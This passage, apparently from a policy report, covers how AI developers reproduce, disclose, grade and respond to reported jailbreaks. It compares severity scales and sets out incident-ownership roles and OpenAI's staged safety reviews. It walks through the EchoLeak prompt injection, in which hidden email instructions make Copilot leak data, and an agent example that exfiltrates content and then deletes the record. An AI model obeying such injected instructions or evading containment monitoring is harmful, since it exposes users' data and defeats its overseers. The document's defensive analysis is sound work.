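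An engineer then repeats the attack in a fresh session, under the conditions the researcher used. Different conditions can easily give a false result:

- A reporter who misses the notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over a blocked request may believe that Fable 5 wrote the answer.
- OpenAI makes Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so the same prompt can fail for one person and work for another.
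- The developer may have updated its safeguards since the researcher's test, in which case a failure today doesn't show that the report was wrong.

The engineer also has to check that the answer is harmful and correct. For the web server, that means running the code against a copy of the server in a sealed test environment. For a biology answer, a specialist has to check it. Without this check, a developer could declare an emergency over an answer that sounds right but is wrong.

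A reported jailbreak could also be permitted use. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It intends to allow all of the benign group and much of the next, which includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. If the reported request is one Anthropic intends to allow, the safeguards may have worked as intended.

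A few failed attempts to reproduce an attack don't disprove the report. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time, five tries will all fail 59% of the time. The engineer needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The success rate also shows how useful the jailbreak is to an attacker. OpenAI's minimum of 50% makes some sense for prompt injection, where the attacker may get only one chance at each victim, but it would be a poor rule for jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker can usually try again.

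The engineer next finds out what else the prompt unlocks, because the researcher may have sent only one example of a universal jailbreak, or the most alarming result of a narrow one. The engineer keeps the method and changes the request, first to another flaw in the same server, then to other software, then to a different kind of attack such as ransomware. Trying a few requests in each area first, as FAR.AI did, saves time. CNAS also recommends checking whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model operates software. The prompts remain useful after the repair. OpenAI, for example, reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests to make sure its safeguards still block them.

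The developer then gives the original task to other public models and ordinary security tools. If they can write the same attack code, the jailbreak has added little, even if the transcript looks alarming. Anthropic did this with the one working exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight other models it tried produced the same demonstration. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same information and a similar number of attempts. A weaker model that has been told which line of code contains the flaw has a much easier task than one that had to find it. The developer also needs to record the date of the test, because the available tools keep improving.

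Meanwhile, as soon as the attack has worked once, other staff should search the usage logs for earlier instances of the same technique, because the person who reported the jailbreak may not have been the first to find it. They exclude the researcher's tests and their own, then check what any remaining users obtained. Finding nothing is weak evidence that nobody else used the technique, because attackers can reword a prompt or spread the work over several accounts. Anthropic says it relies on thorough monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks on Fable 5 quickly. There is little public evidence of how well such searches work.

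Finally, somebody should try the same jailbreak on other developers' models to find out who else needs a warning. This is separate from running the original task on those models without the jailbreak, which shows whether attackers gain anything from it. A jailbreak that works on one model may not work on another, as FAR.AI's very uneven results for different models suggest. Testing a competitor's model for dangerous answers may break the competitor's terms of use, so a developer may need permission or have to ask the competitor to run the test.

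The developer can act before it finishes all this. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Waiting for a complete list of affected models would give attackers more time.

### Telling other developers and the public

Software security has a long-established procedure for this called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets a limited time to fix the flaw, and then the researcher publishes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes a 90-day deadline as the industry standard, and the company aims to follow it when it finds flaws in other people's software. Researchers in its biology programme have no comparable date after which they may publish.

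When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has taken reports since 1988. It brings the affected companies together, arranges how long they keep the flaw secret and publishes an advisory after the repair, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

Software makers need time to fix a flaw partly because their customers have to install the update, but the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for everyone at once. This is a reason for a disclosure deadline much shorter than 90 days for jailbreaks. However, blocking one jailbreak often leaves similar ones working, so publishing the full prompt can still help attackers after the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a sensible agreement under which researchers would keep prompts and harmful answers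 secret but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also notify governments and other affected developers.

Several proposals would give researchers one place to report to:

- FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026, sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. It is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.
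- Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that accepts reports all year, grades them, warns every affected developer at once, and pays researchers from a fund the developers provide. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them.
- CNAS would give the job to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry and authorise publication.

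With a clearinghouse, researchers would no longer depend on one company to answer their emails. But it would hold working attacks on many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. A government office would have the same problem, and developers might be reluctant to share findings with officials who can restrict their models.

Developers can already share attacks directly with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

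## Grading the severity of an attack

Once a developer has confirmed an attack, it has to decide how urgently to respond, and it may have to justify that decision to other companies or a government. A severity rating gives everyone involved a common way to describe how bad the attack is. Software security has had such a rating for about two decades, and AI developers used it as their starting point.

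### How CVSS scores a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the scorer answers eight questions. Four cover how easy the attack is, three cover the damage to the system or its data, and one, called scope, covers whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. A fixed formula turns the answers into the score. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

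CVSS works for an AI system when an attack exposes or damages data. For example, in 2025 the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3.

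| Question | Answer for EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker strike over a network? | Yes | 0.85 |
| Does the attack depend on special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the victim have to do anything? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | Changes the formula |
| How much private data can the attacker read? | A lot | 0.56 |
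| How much data can the attacker alter? | A little | 0.22 |
| Can the attacker make the system unavailable? | No | 0 |

The first four weights give the ease of attack:

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

The last three give the impact:

$$I = 1-(1-0.56)(1-0.22)(1-0) \approx 0.657$$

$$\text{impact} = 7.52\,(I-0.029) - 3.25\,(I-0.02)^{15} \approx 4.72$$

Because the damage spreads, the scorer multiplies the sum of the two results by 1.08, which gives 9.29, and rounds up to 9.3.

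EchoLeak's CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is currently in danger. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers before the public learned of it, so users had nothing to fix, and said it knew of no affected customers. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes this as a general weakness of CVSS, which doesn't consider whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. It cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called SSVC.

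For AI systems that act on a user's behalf, grading what the hijacked system did may be more informative. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0, at which the system ignores the attacker's instructions, to L6, at which it takes a chain of increasingly serious actions. In the example for L6, the system sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. The grade depends on the worst action in the log. When the researchers applied the scale to AgentDojo, a public test of such attacks, they found a defence with an attack success rate of zero that still let through an action outside the system's permitted scope.

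### Why CVSS fails for a jailbreak

Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and gets working code for attacking a hospital's network. The user hasn't read anyone else's data on the developer's system, altered any records or taken the service down, so the answer to all three damage questions is "none". CVSS gives a flaw with no impact a score of 0.0. The damage comes later, at the hospital, and isn't counted in the score for the model's flaw.

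A scorer could argue that getting past a safeguard is a small loss of integrity, the CVSS term for unauthorised changes. If the attacker also needs an ordinary account, the score comes to 4.3, or Medium. But the score would be the same if the jailbreak had produced only a mildly offensive poem, because CVSS doesn't measure what the model's answer enables someone to do.

Scoring the software flaw that the jailbroken model attacks doesn't work either, because answers about the same flaw can differ greatly in usefulness. One might be a few lines of code that crash a program, and another a finished tool for taking control of it. *CyberDualEval* (2026) therefore grades requests by how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting a minimally adequate answer. On its four-level scale, an answer at level 3 gives the attacker a general, reusable way to exploit a flaw but doesn't yet complete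 the attack.

### The two industry scales

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for rating it. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then.

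Both scales have four components. The first two measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two measure how soon it could become a practical problem. The Forum scores every component from 0 to 3, while Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4. The table describes the lowest and highest scores for each component.

| Component | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
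| Capability gain, bottom | Adds nothing to existing tools | Adds nothing to existing models or tools |
| Capability gain, top | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Attacks about as capable as those of a model with no safeguards |
| Breadth, bottom | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it |
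| Breadth, top | Works on many targets and types of attack | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of use, bottom | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it |
| Ease of use, top | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery, bottom | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Takes very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
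| Ease of discovery, top | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up |

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The Forum also adds its scores, and its final ratings run from low to critical.

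Anthropic rates capability gain by how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, and ease of use by how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but produces attacks as good as a top professional's would score high on capability gain and low on ease of use. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those five.

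Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the examples at the two ends of Anthropic's severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

### The four axes from CNAS

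The think tank CNAS made a similar proposal on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic published its criteria. It wants the US government to judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for one question, for a longer conversation, or for a long task in which the model operates other software.
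- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting material is, and whether people could get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Universality, unlocks and diffusion correspond roughly to breadth, capability gain and ease of discovery. Depth has no direct equivalent in the industry scales, although it matters a great deal for models that carry out whole tasks. CNAS recounts that the UK AI Security Institute developed, within hours, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single questions, and extended it within days to tasks with many steps. An assessor could record the difference between those two stages directly on the depth axis, but under Anthropic's scale would have to reflect it in the score for capability gain or ease of use.

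CNAS's diffusion axis also usefully distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the prompt itself. Anyone can paste a prompt, but someone who reads about a technique still has to make it work.

CNAS doesn't assign points or combine its four axes into a total, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about whether a jailbreak is an emergency. However, the axes apply to any kind of harm, while both industry scales cover only cyberattacks.

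### One jailbreak under both scales

Suppose a researcher discovers a one-paragraph prompt that gets past the safeguards of a leading model. The model then finds unknown flaws in software and writes working attacks on them as well as it would without safeguards. No other available tool can do this. The same prompt also works for writing malware and for many other offensive cyber tasks. A novice can paste it in once and leave the model to finish the attack. The researcher found it in an afternoon with an ordinary account and has told only the developer.

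Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor would score it like this:

1. **Capability gain.** The result is expert-level work with severe consequences, so the score is 4. Since it isn't zero, the assessor continues.
2. **Breadth.** The paragraph works for many targets and types of attack, which puts it at the top.
3. **Ease of use.** One paste is enough, so it is at the top here too.
4. **Ease of discovery.** A trusted reporter is keeping the technique secret, so the score is 0, even though finding it took only an afternoon.
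5. **Total.** The assessor adds the scores and converts them into a provisional level.
6. **Adjustment.** The assessor may raise the level but not lower it. An unknown critical flaw in widely used software would be a reason to raise it.

Under the Forum's framework, the scores are:

1. **Capability gain.** The jailbroken model is as capable as the unprotected one, so the score is 3.
2. **Breadth.** Finding flaws and writing malware are unrelated categories, so the score is 3.
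3. **Ease of use.** A novice can start an automated attack, so the score is 3.
4. **Ease of discovery.** The afternoon's work needed no heavy spending or special access, so the score is above 0. But nobody can look the technique up, so it is below 3. That leaves 1 or 2.
5. **Total.** The jailbreak has 10 or 11 of the 12 possible points.

Anthropic's scale therefore gives the secret jailbreak no points for ease of discovery, while the Forum's gives it some because another person could find it just as quickly.

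If the researcher publishes the paragraph, the two scales agree. The jailbreak then gets the top score on every component of both, and it closely resembles Anthropic's example of a CJS-4. Publication adds one or two points to the Forum's total and raises the discovery score in Anthropic's draft from zero to the maximum.

The scales could also disagree about capability gain. For example, a jailbreak might completely remove the safeguards from a model that is only slightly better at hacking than free tools. If an assessor takes Tom's Hardware's description of the Forum's top score literally, the jailbreak gets 3, since the model is now as capable as it would be without safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft it would get a low score, since the attacker has gained very little. The final version of the framework should specify whether to compare the attack with the model's own potential or with what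 attackers already have.

### Log4Shell and the falling score

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to log their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic uses it in three examples in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw at different times.

In the first two cases, the model finds the vulnerability in December 2021, when it would have given the attacker a way into a vast number of systems that nobody was yet defending. In the third case, a model finds it today, and the capability gain is zero. The assessor therefore rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other three components.

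Log4Shell's CVSS score has stayed at 10.0 since 2021 because the flaw is still as damaging to an unpatched server as it was then. The jailbreak's severity falls because its scale measures how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, and an attacker no longer needs it.

This also means that the rating can fall while the danger to the public rises. Once a serious flaw becomes public, attackers can use the published details immediately, but many organisations take weeks to repair their systems. A jailbreak that reveals the flaw then gives attackers little they don't already have, even though more people are exploiting the flaw. The lower rating is appropriate for a developer deciding how fast to repair its own safeguard, but it would be the wrong measure for a hospital deciding how fast to update its servers.

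Finding Log4Shell today rates zero because the flaw is already well known, but that rating covers only one of the many answers a jailbreak can produce. The same technique might find an unknown flaw tomorrow. A developer that tests a new jailbreak only on famous old flaws could rate it far too low, so it should also try the jailbreak on recent or unpublished ones before concluding that attackers gain nothing.

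### A comparison point that moves

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common industry approach. Both scales now use a moving baseline, comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the assessment.

This makes sense for setting the urgency of a repair. An emergency response takes staff time, and a hasty fix can block many legitimate users. Both achieve little if attackers can get the same help from a free tool. The Forum's baseline even includes illegal services. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic until the site fails. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better attack than the ones for sale.

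Over several years, though, a moving baseline can hide a growing danger, because one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. The moving baseline also makes ratings from different years hard to compare. If a developer had ten High jailbreaks in 2026 and two in 2028, the drop could mean that its safeguards improved or that its competitors' got worse.

Counting other jailbroken models as existing tools creates another problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a recent universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Suppose someone then finds a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5. Anthropic could rate it zero because a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol already provides that help, and OpenAI could rate the GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak zero because a jailbroken Fable 5 does too. Neither jailbreak would then be rated severe, even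 though both work on dangerous models.

The scales need a rule about this, and the simplest would be to exclude other models' jailbreaks from the baseline until they have been public and unrepaired for some fixed period. Developers could also publish one score against current tools, to set the urgency of a repair, and another against the tools available on a fixed date, to show whether the overall danger was growing.

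### Adding the scores

Addition is less crude here than it looks. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much each attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, and how many people can find and use it. These factors multiply. A jailbreak that helps twice as many attackers with twice as many tasks could do about four times the harm. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

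$$\log(\text{harm}) \approx \log(\text{gain}) + \log(\text{breadth}) + \log(\text{ease of use}) + \log(\text{ease of discovery})$$

If each point on a component represents multiplying harm by a similar factor, adding points is correct and each level is several times worse than the last, as Anthropic intends. However, nobody has shown that a point of breadth and a point of capability gain represent the same increase in harm.

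Adding the scores also means that a zero on one factor doesn't make the total zero, as it would if they were multiplied. Anthropic therefore needs a separate rule for capability gain. Without it, a useless trick would get most of the available points if everyone knew it and anyone could apply it to any task.

The rule applies only when a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools. One that adds even a little can still get full points for breadth, ease of use and discovery. The Forum's framework may avoid this problem because, according to Tom's Hardware, it uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If that means a small gain limits the final rating, a famous but nearly useless jailbreak can't get the highest rating.

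Conversely, a total score can understate the danger of a narrow attack. Suppose a jailbreak reveals one unknown flaw in software that runs on half the world's servers, but the jailbreak works for nothing else and took a specialist months to find. Under Anthropic's draft, it scores 4 for capability gain and zero for breadth and discovery. Its total would be modest, yet a criminal who had it could do enormous damage.

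A different kind of score shows how much the result depends on what goes into the sum. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models and rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

$$10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.30\,R + 0.30\,F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of companies whose models are affected, $M$ the share of models affected, $R$ the share of subjects for which the technique works, and $F$ how completely the answers match the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models. It works for two of three subjects and has an $F$ of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95.

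A jailbreak that works perfectly for all three subjects but on only one of the ten models scores 6.65, slightly less, even if that model is the only one capable of serious harm, because the formula has no term for capability gain. 0DIN's score also moves in the opposite direction from the industry scales when a jailbreak spreads. It rises as more companies' models become vulnerable, while a rating on Anthropic's scale may fall because the attacker has more alternatives. 0DIN's score is therefore useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but much less useful for deciding whether to restrict one model.

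### A total that may only go up

Under Anthropic's draft, the calculated level is a minimum. An assessor can raise it for reasons such as these:

- A particular answer is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick way to repair the weakness.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others that are still open.

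The first reason covers attacks that are narrow but devastating. The rule that nobody may lower the severity level is also sensible, because a company under commercial pressure has a motive to play down a bad result.

But the rule against lowering the level applies only to the total, so an assessor who wants a lower rating can still give the components lower scores. Capability gain is the easiest one to use this way, because a zero there ends the assessment. As in the tests that follow a report, a weaker model that has been told where a flaw is may appear to match a stronger one that had to find it. A developer that made this comparison would get a zero without breaking the rule.

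Anthropic also has to reconcile the minimum with the Log4Shell example, in which the rating falls over time. The two are compatible if the minimum applies to a single assessment and the developer may reassess later. In that case, each rating needs a date, and somebody has to decide how often a developer can reassess. Otherwise, a developer could reassess each time a rival released a model until the rating fell far enough.

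### Jailbreaks that are still secret

A secret jailbreak is less urgent than a public one, so secrecy can reasonably lower its severity rating. This may also help researchers and developers cooperate, since a developer can respond calmly to a private report.

The difficulty is that a reporter's silence says nothing about who else might find the same technique. Suppose ten capable groups are attacking a model and each has a 5% chance of finding it in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds within the month is

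$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A trusted reporter's promise not to publish doesn't cover those ten groups. Another attacker may already be using the jailbreak and would have no reason to tell anyone.

This scoring rule also creates awkward incentives. A developer can keep a rating down by persuading the researcher to stay quiet, and a researcher can raise it by threatening to publish. Critics already object to confidentiality agreements with no end date, and the rule would give developers another reason to want them.

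The Forum's approach seems better, because its score depends on the money, access and equipment needed to find the technique. A jailbreak that took an afternoon to find scores fairly high even while it is secret. Developers could still record separately whether it has been published, and update the record when that changes.

### Developers grading themselves

Software makers often score their own flaws under CVSS, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. With jailbreaks, however, a high score may force the company that assigned it to withdraw its main product, and outsiders usually can't check the score because the prompts and answers are confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and set the timetable for repairs on their own.

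The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organisation to maintain the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author helped to found AIVSS and admits to being biased. The founding members of AIVSS also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not end it.

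A neutral scale wouldn't help much if developers still assigned the scores. It would be more useful for two teams, one of them from outside the company, to score the same jailbreaks separately and publish how often they disagreed. Even if they agreed closely, their scores could be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a panel of AI judges agreed closely on the severity of attacks, but all of them tended to miss attacks that escalated over several steps. Two teams of security specialists could also make the same mistakes as each other.

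### No equivalent for biology

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's both exclude biology, although a biological attack could be more catastrophic than the misuse they cover. In its biology bounty programme, Anthropic grades answers at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. The grades determine how much Anthropic pays a researcher, but they don't give a government or another developer a severity level to discuss.

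0DIN's score covers biology. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules for chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation, illicit drugs and copyright violations. Each module measures how much prohibited content a model produces. This measures how well the jailbreak works, not how much danger it adds, because an answer can contain a lot of prohibited content that an attacker could already find in a library.

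Developers couldn't simply apply the cyber scales to biology. An engineer can test attack code on a copy of a server in a sealed environment, but nobody should make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. Ratings of capability gain would therefore depend largely on expert judgement.

The breadth component would also need a different top score. The Forum's framework gives full marks only to a jailbreak that works in two unrelated categories of attack. But a jailbreak that covered every step of one route to a biological weapon could be catastrophic even if it helped with nothing else. Anthropic recognises part of this when it notes that, where harm depends on completing several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover them all. A biology scale could score breadth mainly by the share of a route to harm that the jailbreak unlocks.

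A baseline that moves as other models improve would be riskier here too. If several companies' models could already help with a biological weapon, one more might add little, but each would still be dangerous enough to justify an urgent repair. With a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological capability threshold, the last model would not be rated zero just because the others could already help.

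### What a rating requires a developer to do

Neither industry scale specifies a level at which a developer must restrict a model. The Forum says that developers should handle even an attack rated zero through their ordinary procedures. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. This promise concerns how quickly it will respond. CNAS wants responses, which range from a repair to identity checks or the loss of public access, to be stronger and faster for higher risks, but it doesn't say which combination of ratings on its axes should lead to which response.

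The cutoff in a rule such as "restrict the model at High or above" would be hard to defend. If two assessors differ by one point on each of the Forum's four components, their totals can differ by four points out of twelve, so one could see a routine repair where the other saw an emergency. A threshold would be more reliable if it depended mainly on capability gain, with the other components setting the deadline for a repair.

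The Frontier Model Forum finds cyber thresholds difficult to set, partly because the same skills serve attackers and defenders, and partly because advanced skills soon become common. Anthropic draws a rough line for finding software flaws. It wants to keep from attackers any jailbreak that lets Fable 5 reliably find types of flaw that no other model can find. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it too. This doesn't settle the cases in between, such as when one rival model can find the flaw, or when several can but only at ten times the cost.

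The right response also depends on what the jailbroken model can reach. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems without supervision. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in the first and a disaster in the second, yet it would get the same rating on either scale. SSVC, the framework that CISA now uses for software flaws, takes such circumstances into account and produces a decision about how to respond rather than a score.

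Until the industry settles these questions, a developer that announces a "High" jailbreak should publish the component scores, the date and the tools it used for comparison. A customer whose model only answers questions about parcel deliveries could then decide differently from one whose model has the passwords to a power company's network.

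## Assigning an owner and notifying authorities

A severity rating helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. In the earlier example, where a researcher reports a jailbreak on a Friday evening, the engineer who reproduces the attack may not be allowed to switch anything off. The executive with that authority may be on a plane, and the lawyer who knows the reporting deadlines may not hear of the attack until Monday.

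An **incident owner** is the named person or team responsible for handling an attack from when it is confirmed until the case is closed. The owner keeps a dated log, assigns each task to a specific person with a deadline, makes sure someone answers the researcher, and refers each decision to whoever has the authority to make it. The owner closes the case only after someone has tested the repair and sent any legally required notices. The owner doesn't have to be senior or the best expert on the attack, but there should be only one at a time, because two teams sharing the job can each assume the other has called the regulator.

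### Four separate powers

An attack calls for four decisions:

1. Does the attack work?
2. How severe is it?
3. Should the company restrict the model while it works on a repair?
4. When may it restore full access?

One person could make all four decisions, and in a small company one person probably will. But the later decisions could then influence the earlier ones. Someone who would have to defend a shutdown to customers has a reason to give the jailbreak a low score for capability gain. An engineer who has spent a weekend reproducing the attack may rate it too high.

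The decisions to restrict a model and to restore access are best made by different people because mistakes have different consequences. A company can undo a mistaken restriction within hours, but it can't recall attack code that a user has already copied. The power to restrict should therefore belong to someone who can act immediately. Restoring access is rarely urgent for safety, so that decision can wait for better evidence. Commercial pressure is strongest at this stage because every further day of restriction costs revenue, so the decision is best left to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on sales.

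Splitting the powers also creates more ways for the process to stall. Suppose four people each hold one power, and each is reachable 90% of the time. The chance that all four are reachable is

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

If each has a deputy who is also reachable 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two can be reached is 99%, and the chance that the whole process works rises to

$$0.99^4 \approx 96\%$$

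The calculation assumes that people are unavailable independently. A public holiday or company retreat breaks that assumption, so the deputy should preferably work in another time zone.

### An illustrative assignment

The table below is an invented example, with deputies in brackets. Time limits run from when the report arrives, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Provisional level | Confirms the attack | Sets the severity | May restrict the model | May restore it |
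|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Safeguards engineer (a colleague), 3 working days | Incident owner (deputy owner), 5 working days | Product lead (safety lead), at the next planned update | Product lead (safety lead) |
| Medium | On-call engineer (second on call), 24 hours | Incident owner with a specialist (deputy owner), 2 days | Safety lead (incident owner), 3 days | Safety lead (deputy safety lead) |
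| High | On-call engineer (second on call), 4 hours | Safety lead (deputy safety lead), 12 hours | Incident owner (deputy owner), 1 hour after the rating | Safety lead and an outside assessor (a deputy for each) |
| Critical | On-call engineer (second on call), 1 hour | Safety lead and an outside assessor (a deputy for each), 4 hours | Incident owner (deputy owner), immediately after confirmation | Chief executive (a deputy chosen in advance), if the safety lead and the assessor agree in writing |

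The level has to be provisional because nobody can rate an attack before confirming it. Until the real rating is ready, whoever opens the report sets the level as if everything in it were true. If the Friday researcher writes at 8 p.m. and claims that the prompt works for every kind of cyberattack, the company treats the report as Critical. An engineer must confirm it by 9 p.m., the owner can restrict the model immediately, and the rating is due by midnight. If the rating is Medium, the safety lead takes over the decision about the restriction.

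At the Critical level, the owner may restrict the model before anyone has finished the rating, but can't restore it. The chief executive can restore it, but not alone. A company could reasonably choose other job titles and shorter or longer limits, but leaving a cell empty would be harder to justify.

### Who holds these powers on paper

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted 12 companies with published safety policies. All 12 policies included some form of accountability, and nine set conditions for halting deployment plans. Those conditions apply when a company discovers a dangerous ability before it has suitable safeguards. They don't specify who decides what to do when someone breaks the safeguards of a model that millions of people already use.

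Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Platform safety teams handle day-to-day enforcement. According to OpenAI (2025), they write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, and act against violations.

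OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. An incident can come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow the plan to decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the incident and look for its cause, and the company checks whether it has to report the incident to anyone outside. These steps cover most of an incident owner's work, but the framework doesn't give a job title for the person in charge of an incident. It does list by title the people who may propose changes to the document, including the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel.

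Anthropic's policy used to be more explicit about jailbreaks. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy and approved decisions to train or deploy models. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic also promised to develop and practise internal procedures for severe jailbreaks, including limiting access in emergencies it could not handle otherwise. The policy didn't specify who would order such a limit, though the officer would be an obvious candidate.

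Before Google DeepMind makes a model above a capability threshold generally available, a corporate governance body must find the model's safety case adequate. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework gave the AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body. A council can review a safety case over several weeks, but it's unclear who would act on its behalf if an attack were found at night.

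None of these policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind names an owner for jailbreak incidents, though each company may well have one internally. Publishing a job title would be enough, and publishing an employee's name could expose that person to harassment. Without a published title, a researcher, customer or government official doesn't know whom to call, and nobody outside the company can check whether the person who rated an attack is also responsible for the product's revenue.

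### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

In its statement of 18 November 2026 on safety cases and reviews, OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, OpenAI trains models without access to the live internet, inside sandboxes and virtual machines with further barriers around them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT Home describes another system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches.

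Once OpenAI moves a model into internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code. Isolation is then no longer the main protection, and OpenAI relies more on training the model to behave as intended, system-level safeguards and live monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around security limits or send data outside. In the external stage, OpenAI must also guard against misuse by customers.

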